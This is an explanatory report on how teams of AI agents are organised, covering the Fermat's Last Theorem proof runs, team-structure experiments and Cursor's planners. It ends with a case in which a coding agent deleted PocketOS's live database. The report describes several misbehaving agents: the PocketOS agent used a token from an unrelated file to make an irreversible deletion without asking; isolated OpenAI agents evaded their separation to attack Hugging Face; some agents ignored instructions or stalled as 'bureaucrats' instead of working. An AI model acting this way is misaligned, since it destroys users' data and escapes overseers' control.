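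An agent splits up a hard statement by proving that it follows from simpler ones, which may still be unproved. For example, one agent might prove a theorem about networks by assuming three lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof). Each lemma has its own card, and another agent can prove it without reading or compiling the main theorem. When the last lemma is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved too. The links between cards form a dependency graph, where any agent can see which statements are still unproved and what depends on them.

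An agent that finished a card could therefore find its next task in the graph instead of asking a superior. The rules for cards also set in advance how agents would hand work to each other, much as common procedures do for fire crews from different agencies. Agents could search the descriptions for a result they needed, and the platform's instructions were to do so before writing a new statement.

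Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Lean could not do this, because there was no proof yet to check. An agent that tries to prove a false statement, or builds on one, is wasting its time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, gives several examples. On the ninth day an agent found a false statement at 10.10 a.m., and by 12.54 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

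The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma, and the reviewer that had approved it rechecked its own argument and found it was wrong.

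The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published the proof in September. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

People did very little of the detailed work. They chose the goal and wrote its one-line statement in Lean, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, such as a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. The agents divided up the proof, wrote and reviewed the other statements, and chose which cards to work on. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to invent the overall argument. Every proof had to pass Lean's checks.

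That veto applied to one card at a time, so cards that passed individually could still fail as a set. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, neither statement has been established, even though each proof is valid. The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later they built them all as a single project. Two outside checking programs also accepted the result. When a person on the team asked excitedly whether the theorem was done, one agent decided to explain that the platform's "proved" mark still needed this independent check.

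Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the success. But the successful run also used new agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working, so the platform may explain only part of the success. DAPLab calls the result evidence that agents' working environment matters as much as the model, but one success after two simultaneous changes can't support such a precise comparison. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about smaller projects on the platform, saying they cannot separate the effects of better models and better tools.

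Prove2Me did not eliminate repeated work either. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. By Claude's count, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contained the same basic lemma. Much of this repetition came from keeping the cards independent. An agent could work on a card without waiting for anyone else, but it often copied material that a more integrated project would have shared.

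### A thousand agents and a database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, which Anthropic published in November. The run had one lead agent and 999 worker agents. It did not use Prove2Me, and no researcher directed the work.

Each agent had Lean, a private copy of the project, and its own virtual machine without internet access. It could submit work from its copy to a shared main version, where a program checked every proof. All the agents could read from and write to a shared database. Anthropic told the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts. It told the worker agents to expect assignments and to ask the lead if one was unclear. The agents had to work out the rest of their organisation themselves, although software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going. A separate safety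 program checked each command and file edit before it ran.

A Russian news report, iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes the run stage by stage. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five tables in the database, for assigning work, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. These were in effect a simple version of the shared record that Prove2Me had provided in August.

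The team had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. The lead first assigned about one group of 16 or 17 workers to each statement. This was a sensible way to start because the lead did not yet know which statements were hard.

After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and the workers had judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead temporarily set those 47 aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. The workers knew how hard their own statements were, but only someone who could compare their reports could see where the whole team would be most useful. The lead did not have to tell any worker how to write a proof.

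The team then went back to the harder statements, and the workers gradually began creating and claiming their own subtasks without waiting for the lead. If the lead had spent ten seconds choosing each worker's next task, one round of assignments would have taken more than two and three-quarter hours. With the database, a worker could claim an open task at once and the others could see that it was taken.

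The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 workers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, splitting any piece that was still too large. They finished 28.4 hours into the run, and 18 minutes later Lean confirmed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

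The choices therefore moved back and forth between the lead and the workers:

| Stage | Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | What to prove, and who leads | Anthropic's staff |
| First ten minutes | How to record and share the work | Lead |
| First assignment | Which group takes which statement | Lead |
| After 27 minutes | Which statements are too hard for now | Workers judged, lead postponed them |
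| Return to the hard statements | How to split the work, and who takes each part | Increasingly the workers |
| Langlands–Tunnell | Whether to put most of the team on it | Lead |
| Langlands–Tunnell | How to divide it into 2,418 parts | Workers |

In an ordinary hierarchy, ten levels would cause serious control loss. If each handover preserved 90% of the superior's purpose, only about 35% would remain at the bottom. A chain of proofs doesn't lose meaning this way, because Lean will accept the statement at the top only if the pieces below prove it. Workers could waste hours by dividing a problem badly, but they could not accidentally prove a slightly different theorem and have it accepted in place of the right one.

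The agents' forecasts were much less reliable than their proofs. One morning in August, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the work on Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that day. If the lead had believed the 1% estimate for Langlands–Tunnell, it might have given up. It could safely ignore the estimate because it had hundreds of workers with little else to do, and a failed attempt would have wasted only computing time.

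### What the second team already had

The second run took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first. It used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the second team started with much more, so these figures do not show that one lead and 999 workers are a better arrangement than dozens of agents with Prove2Me.

In the first run, in August, the agents started from the one-line goal and what other people had already formalised. In the second run, Anthropic also gave them 59 intermediate statements, the definitions those statements needed, 47 lemmas that the first team had proved and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The first run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the second used an early version of Fable 5.2.

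The definitions were probably especially helpful. Agents cannot safely build on a definition until it is right, and agents who define the same thing differently cannot easily use each other's results. The 59 statements also gave the team the upper part of a plan, so the lead could assign work within minutes.

The second run shows that agents can coordinate on a huge proof without a platform designed for mathematics, at least when they start with a good outline. To find out whether they needed a lead, researchers would have to vary the team's structure while keeping the model and the task the same.

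### Sixteen agents without a lead

A smaller project in February 2026 had no lead. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

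Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious unsolved problem, and claimed it by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software let only one succeed and the other had to pick something else, so nobody had to answer questions about who was doing what.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The lock files could not help, because they only kept agents apart when there were separate tasks to claim.

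Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, divided the task by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This test made it possible for the agents to work in parallel, looking for different bugs in different files, without Carlini giving orders about individual bugs.

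He also had to strengthen the tests near the end because the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones. In most of this project, the agents chose the tasks and a person designed the conditions to make their choices fit together.

### Thirty thousand agents and a textbook

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate organisation of agents, which formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. The project used about 30,000 agents in total, though not all at once. Some wrote the statements, others proved them, and reviewers judged both the mathematics and the code before anything joined the main version. Agents reported problems in a shared list of issues, and maintenance agents tried to solve them.

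The team formalised all 340 of its chosen theorems and definitions, but coordination was wasteful. Agents working on different chapters defined the same mathematical object three times. Someone then wrote a shared definition to replace them, so there were briefly four. Every change had to go through a single queue to reach the main version, and other changes often made it out of date while it waited. Agents that gave up on the queue reported new issues, which brought in more agents and made the queue longer.

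Some agents also ignored instructions. They were supposed to leave alone any theorem that the book mentions but does not prove. When one agent wrote down such a theorem without marking it, it looked like any other open task on the shared list, so other agents tried to prove it. In one case they began to develop a whole additional theory.

Gloeckle and colleagues found no ideal level of control. When they required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, some became "LLM bureaucrats", who wrote explanations of why they could not proceed instead of solving the problem. Under looser rules, agents took more initiative but also produced more duplicate code and mismatched conventions. The researchers adjusted the rules several times during the run. They also paused the run a few times and had separate agents investigate what was holding up each unfinished theorem.

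They concluded that a dependency graph would have saved effort, because their software kept restarting agents whose tasks were still blocked. Prove2Me has such a graph, and Chen and colleagues report that six agents using it formalised another textbook in 13 days, writing slightly more code than the 30,000 agents had. The six agents used newer models and worked on a different book, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much effort the graph saved.

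### Work that is harder to check

Even in mathematics, Lean does not guarantee that definitions and statements express what was intended. In the textbook project, agents wrote two definitions of a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers, and both were wrong. Agents still proved the lemmas that happened to be true of the wrong definitions, and Lean accepted the proofs. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not fix the definition. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

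This was less dangerous for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final result was one short statement that people could read and compare with Mathlib's version. A mistaken definition along the way might have made the proof harder or impossible, but could not have changed the meaning of the final statement. A textbook has hundreds of results that matter in their own right, so someone has to check the meaning of each. The same problem has come up on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' agents tackle open mathematical problems. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some agents there have produced valid proofs for incorrectly formulated questions.

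Checks also do little for qualities they do not measure. Lean made sure that the first Fermat proof was correct, but no automatic check required it to be readable, general or easy to maintain. In Claude's assessment, it is none of these and would fail most of Mathlib's entry rules. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, more than 5,600 files needed individual repair. A manager who checks only one feature of delegated work can expect similar problems with the features left unchecked.

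Ordinary software is harder to check than a proof. The agents' compiler passed 99% of most of its test suites, yet it failed to build some programs, and the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of its optimisations switched off. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. The parts may also interact in ways that testing them separately doesn't reveal. Carlini found pairs of files that worked when the compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both.

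Much of the work in companies and governments has no comparable test. No program can check whether a hiring decision was right or a negotiating position was wise. People could still use a shared record to see what others are doing and avoid some duplicate work. But an entry marked "done" would mean only that someone believed the task was done, and a superior would have to trust that person or spend time checking.

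Review by other agents can fill part of this gap. The agents in the first Fermat run had to judge whether statements were true before Lean could help, and they caught many errors by questioning each other. They also approved false statements, sometimes with confident arguments. A missed error in that run would eventually have shown up as a proof that nobody could complete, but in work without such a test it could become part of the result.

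Failed attempts also do more harm in most other work. The lead could assign 750 workers to a theorem that one of them thought nearly hopeless, because a wrong proof did no harm and they could try again. A fire chief cannot send firefighters up a burning tower as freely, because they could die, and an agent with access to a company's live systems may not be able to undo what it tries.

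## Experiments on who decides in a team of AI agents

Neither Fermat run shows how much its way of organising the agents contributed. Other researchers have tried to measure this by giving the same tasks to teams that differ mainly in who decides. Their results conflict, partly because some teams used far more computation than the single agents they beat.

### Five structures

Most of these experiments compare some of the five structures that Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define:

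| Structure | Who talks to whom | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent |
| Independent agents | Nobody | A program joins their answers without comparing them |
| Lead with workers | The lead and each worker | The lead |
| Peers | Everyone | The group, after rounds of debate |
| Mixture | The lead and each worker, and some workers with each other | The lead |

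Even under a lead agent, the workers choose how to do their own parts of the task. Team structures differ in who divides the task, who sees the results and who can reject them.

### How much a lead can take in

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, which has to hold its instructions, what it has read and its own earlier work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool made up of a lead agent and several workers. The software cut off anything in the lead's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead saved its plan elsewhere before it started.

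Suppose ten workers each read 100,000 tokens of web pages. Together they read a million tokens, five times what a lead with a 200,000-token context can hold. If each sends back a 2,000-token summary, the lead reads 2% as much text as the workers did. With 1,000 workers, even 200-token summaries would fill the lead's context and leave no room for the plan. A larger context raises these limits, but a larger team or a longer job can fill it too.

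The bigger problem is that a worker has to guess what the lead will need. A worker studying one company can't know that a detail about its supplier matters to a colleague studying another company, so it may leave the detail out. Anthropic reduced this loss by letting workers save their full results in shared files and send the lead only a reference, which the lead can use to open the original.

Orders to the workers can also be too short. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches about supply chains in 2025. Unlike Moltke's officers, these workers knew nothing about the situation except what was in the order. Anthropic then instructed the lead to give each worker an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources,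 and clear boundaries.

Dividing the work can also protect the lead's context. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, runs teams in which planner agents only divide work and worker agents only carry it out. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin suspects that this separation helps more than having many agents work at the same time. A planner's context never fills with programming details, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow job.

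### The same budget for every structure

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes the first version, from December 2025, which covered 180 combinations of model, structure and task. The current version covers 260 and uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. Every structure received the same instructions, tools and total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

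The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in three of the six sets of tasks, averaged over the models:

| | Financial analysis | Crafting objects in Minecraft | Repairing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35 | 57 | 52 |
| Independent agents | 55 | 17 | 44 |
| Lead with workers | 63 | 28 | 51 |
| Peers | 61 | 33 | 49 |
| Mixture | 60 | 35 | 51 |

In financial analysis, a lead agent with workers did 81% better than a single agent. One worker could study news about regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the lead then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less.

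Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to list the available materials and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the materials. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these crafting tasks.

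Across all six sets of tasks, using a team had almost no effect on average, a loss of 0.3%, so there is no useful general answer to whether teams are better. The tiny token budget probably made the losses worse, because messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. Agents with much larger budgets might lose less.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold under a lead, who could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% for single agents, and teams with a lead failed about as often as single agents. A lead's checks seem useful, but failure rates differed far less than the 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold figures suggest.

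Another widely quoted result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted 94% of 16 new combinations of model and task. Office tasks are an exception, with single agents solving 63% of them and teams of peers 66%. Under the strictest statistical test, the study confirms only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team. The evidence that extra agents help less on easier tasks is weaker. The 45% figure comes from 2025 models on a small budget, and there is little reason to expect the same number for later models.

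### More agents or more computation

Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed computing budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little compute to reason well. Companies have since run teams of thousands by increasing the budget. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest.

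The main benefit of large teams may be speed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of ten or 30 caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes how speed grows with team size with a parameter λ that economists apply to human teams. In the usual form of the model, n agents work n^λ times as fast as one. Understanding AI reports that he estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for one OpenAI model. A hundred of its agents would then finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as much computation.

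If a team of agents outperforms a single agent but uses more computation, the result doesn't show that the team's structure is better. In Anthropic's own test, its multi-agent research tool scored 90% higher than a single agent. But its teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. In a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

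In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while independent agents found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in the core of each project. About half of the team's flaws were outside the core, and within it Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the freedom to choose where to search did lead the team to different flaws.

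Experiments that give single agents and teams the same amount of computation have produced conflicting results. A Stanford study of reasoning about text found that a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team, because each handover can lose information. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* adds that teams pulled ahead when the researchers badly corrupted the text, and that teams helped weaker models more. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. According to Understanding AI, teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results, since a long project can fill a single agent's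 context while a short reasoning problem cannot.

### Appointing a chief executive

Anthropic also tested the effect of telling a group of agents who is in charge. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and the group's code. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and cooperate. A second listed the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. The third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

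The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace no human player could follow. The model made a much bigger difference to how the agents worked together. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and a change took effect only when someone merged it into the main version. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their work and regularly built on each other's files.

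This is decent evidence that a title alone does not coordinate a team. It is weaker evidence that leads are useless, because all the games were so poor that a modest benefit from a chief executive might not have shown. The chief executive also had authority but no easier way to keep track of the 79 other agents.

Agents running on the same model are more prone to collide because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently created a branch, or separate line of work, with the same name. People given similar instructions would probably have varied more. Carlini's compiler agents had the same trouble when they all tried to fix the same bug. A lead or a shared task list can prevent these collisions.

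### Facts and aims that a team loses

In a hidden-profile test, a group has all the facts it needs, but no member has them all. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann, who has three strengths, and Ben, who has four. Every agent knows all three of Ann's strengths but only one of Ben's, and each knows a different one. Unless they share what they know about Ben, they will choose Ann.

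Anthropic gave choices like this to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the shared evidence was misleading them. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

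In discussions, agents tend to repeat what everyone already knows. Appointing a lead would not necessarily fix this, because workers might also leave the decisive facts out of their reports. If all the facts fit in one agent's context, the obvious solution is to give them all to that agent. Otherwise, a shared record of every fact seems safer than a discussion.

Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of AI agents performed worse than their best member even when told who that was, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). The teams tended to compromise between that member's opinion and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

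Teams can lose sight of aims in a similar way. Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS in which teams scored higher than single agents on commercial goals but lower on ethics in all 12 simulated tasks. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models. When a bank wanted more profit from new loans, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, while the team planned a campaign aimed at people in poor areas. Agents looking up information or forecasting profits concentrated on their own parts, and ignored colleagues' messages about ethics or left those colleagues out of later conversations. This is control loss, though the superior's aim was lost between specialists rather than as it passed down through many levels.

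### How much to delegate

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gradually varied how much a team of five agents could decide for itself, instead of comparing a few fixed structures. In one of their two setups, a central planner chooses workers, reviews their results and orders corrections. The other is a network with no planner, where whichever agent has a task can do it, split it or pass it on.

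A setting, d, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the planner gets the whole request, and at 1 the network does. In between, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each to the planner or the network at random. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and each goes to the network with probability 2d. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2d − 1. For example, the network gets about half of the small pieces at d = 0.25 and about half of the larger ones at d = 0.75.

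Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at both ends and at the best setting in between. The agents kept experience from earlier training, and one set of exam questions appears twice because the agents trained on different material:

| | All to planner | Best in between | Share of pieces sent to network at that setting | All to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
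| Reasoning puzzles | 21.7 | 88.7 | nearly all | 95.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 61.9 | 66.7 | 20% | 48.1 |
| Exam questions, trained on puzzles | 66.2 | 85.6 | all | 84.1 |
| Exam questions, trained on similar questions | 70.5 | 84.8 | half or almost none (tied) | 64.3 |
| Graduate-level questions | 55.8 | 73.0 | almost none | 55.4 |
| A further reasoning set (SMFR) | 24.3 | 41.1 | almost none | 4.2 |

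An intermediate setting won in five of the six tests, but this is not strong evidence for a compromise between central control and delegation, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate setting would win about five of six tests by chance. Some of the gaps, such as the 17 points on graduate-level questions, are too large for chance. But that best score came from sending almost every piece to the planner, and the best score on one set of exam questions came from sending every piece to the network. In all these winning settings, someone divided the question first, and Peng and colleagues warn that this division may explain much of the gain.

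Results also varied more between runs when the pieces were larger. Larger pieces left more choices to whoever received them, so small differences early on could lead to different answers.

In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (December 2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues tested a structure that changes during the task. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 hard research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning. The phased system first explored alternatives, then had a team check each promising answer. The results suggest that agents should work independently while looking for ideas and together when checking them for mistakes. Each system solved only five more problems than the one before, so the exact percentages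 are uncertain.

Lattimer and colleagues also arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement scored up to 13 percentage points higher, but which was better depended on the task. Management researchers reached a similar conclusion about human organisations long ago and called it contingency theory.

### Two planners, two designs

Duplicate decisions are a serious problem in large software projects. In Cursor's teams, two planners that had no information about each other sometimes designed the same component in different ways, which Lin calls split-brain design. Checking each part separately would not catch this, because both designs may work.

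Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions instead of passing them down, and to ensure that no two branches of the work have to settle the same question. Agents record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document. If two planners unknowingly contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the links show which code has to change. When two workers change the same file in conflicting ways, a neutral agent resolves the conflict.

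In July 2026 Cursor tested its old and new systems by having them rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and did not see the tests Cursor would use to grade the result. After four hours the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%.

The difference was largest with a model called Grok 4.5. Under the old system, its agents saved 68,000 changes in under two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts, so Cursor paused the run. The agents had split the program into 54 packages, three of which were separate attempts at the same database language. Under the new system, they had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and settled early on nine packages.

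Both systems had planners and workers, so the comparison cannot show that planners are necessary. Cursor also changed many things at once, including the software that stores the code and the way agents review each other's work. The comparison does show that a hierarchy can produce chaos if nobody decides which planner is responsible for what.

The test cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, but $1,339 for similar quality with Opus 4.8 planning and a cheap model doing the work. Lin concludes that a large project needs the best model only for a few decisions, such as how to divide up the work and which design to choose. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in web searches, where capable workers mattered more than a capable lead. Workers need more ability when their own choices are harder. A worker searching the web must judge every page it finds, while one following a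 detailed design has little left to decide.

### Direction or self-organisation

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design organisations for their agents. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong, because AI can also learn to organise work. Some evidence supports him. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, and Understanding AI reports that these models create structures to suit the task. In Anthropic's games, newer models also merged more of their work, regardless of the instructions about who was in charge. The lead agent in the second Fermat run set up its own database for sharing work.

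But agents that organise themselves may choose a bad structure. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 GPT agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, without appointing a leader. Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft* reports that the agents wrote to the first name on the list, Ada, which became leader without a vote. The others waited for its approval before acting, which made Ada a bottleneck. On the first night 34 agents died. After the third night Ada told everyone to stay in shelters until they received short tasks, and food ran low. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents once spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser.

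Teams without a leader can fail in a different way. In an earlier Cursor experiment, agents with equal status shared one file and used locks to claim work. According to d3dev, they failed to release the locks and made small, safe changes while none took on the hard problems. Cursor added planners for this reason. Carlini's leaderless team did better as long as it had separate failing tests to divide up.

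The case for central direction is therefore strongest when many parts depend on the same decision, such as the design of a database, and agents can't easily see that they have made it differently. Someone has to make that decision once and record it where the others will find it. When the parts are independent and a test can show whether each is finished, agents can choose their own tasks from a shared list, and a lead who assigns each task only adds delay. A short sequence of dependent steps suits a single agent, as long as everything relevant fits in its context.

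Checks from above also need limits. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), an experiment with simulated companies run by agents, a critic with rigid numerical limits left a company unable to act over fifty simulated years. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes another simulated company in which a quality engineer could find defects but only the supply department could stop a faulty batch. The two exchanged about 1,300 messages without going through the chief executive. Giving the engineer a veto over faulty batches might have made many of these messages unnecessary.

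Agents can also organise themselves well to pursue a goal their superiors never wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They formed teams and divided the work without anyone telling them to. Infobae reported that more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in once agents on their forum had worked out how to do it. Investigators found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought helping the others would be useful.

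## An AI agent deletes a company's database

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had abandoned their task, but an agent can also do serious damage while trying to complete an ordinary one. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor's programming tool with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

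### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. This roughly means that its login details were not the ones the system required. The agent decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single instruction, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

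The deletion seemed to have erased the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

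In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site backups of every customer's data in case of disaster. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered everything, and Crane confirmed the data was back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

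When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it after the event, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording.

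### Choices that came before the agent's

The agent chose to delete the volume, but it could do so only because of choices that people had made earlier:

| Earlier choice | Who made it | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes at once | Railway | The 48-hour delay that its website already had |
| A token for web addresses could also delete storage | Railway designed the tokens, and Crane created this one | A token limited to its purpose |
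| The token was in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS | Storing it out of the agent's reach |
| The agent could send the instruction without approval | Cursor and PocketOS | Software that made it wait for a person |
| The model tried to remove an obstacle instead of reporting it | Anthropic, through training | Training the model to stop and ask |
| PocketOS had no recent copy of its data elsewhere | PocketOS | A daily copy with another provider |

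Crane writes that every Railway token has power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, and that Crane's was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway did not make the difference obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works but apparently not what it can do there. A staging token would have protected the live database, but a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete its storage.

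Railway's API handled the agent's instruction just as it would have handled a person's. Abdelwahab notes that people know staging and production (the live system) are different, even when the API handles them the same way. The old arrangement thus relied on the user's judgement to prevent actions that the permissions allowed. PocketOS replaced the user with an agent whose judgement was less reliable, while the permissions stayed the same. Nobody had given the agent the right to delete the database (formal authority), but in practice it had the power to do so (real authority).

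Control therefore depended partly on permissions that people had set long before that Friday. A narrow permission, like a lock on a nuclear weapon, blocks an action even if nobody is watching.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected all its customers. Early coverage such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* largely followed his account. He also argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the services an agent can reach have to enforce limits themselves.

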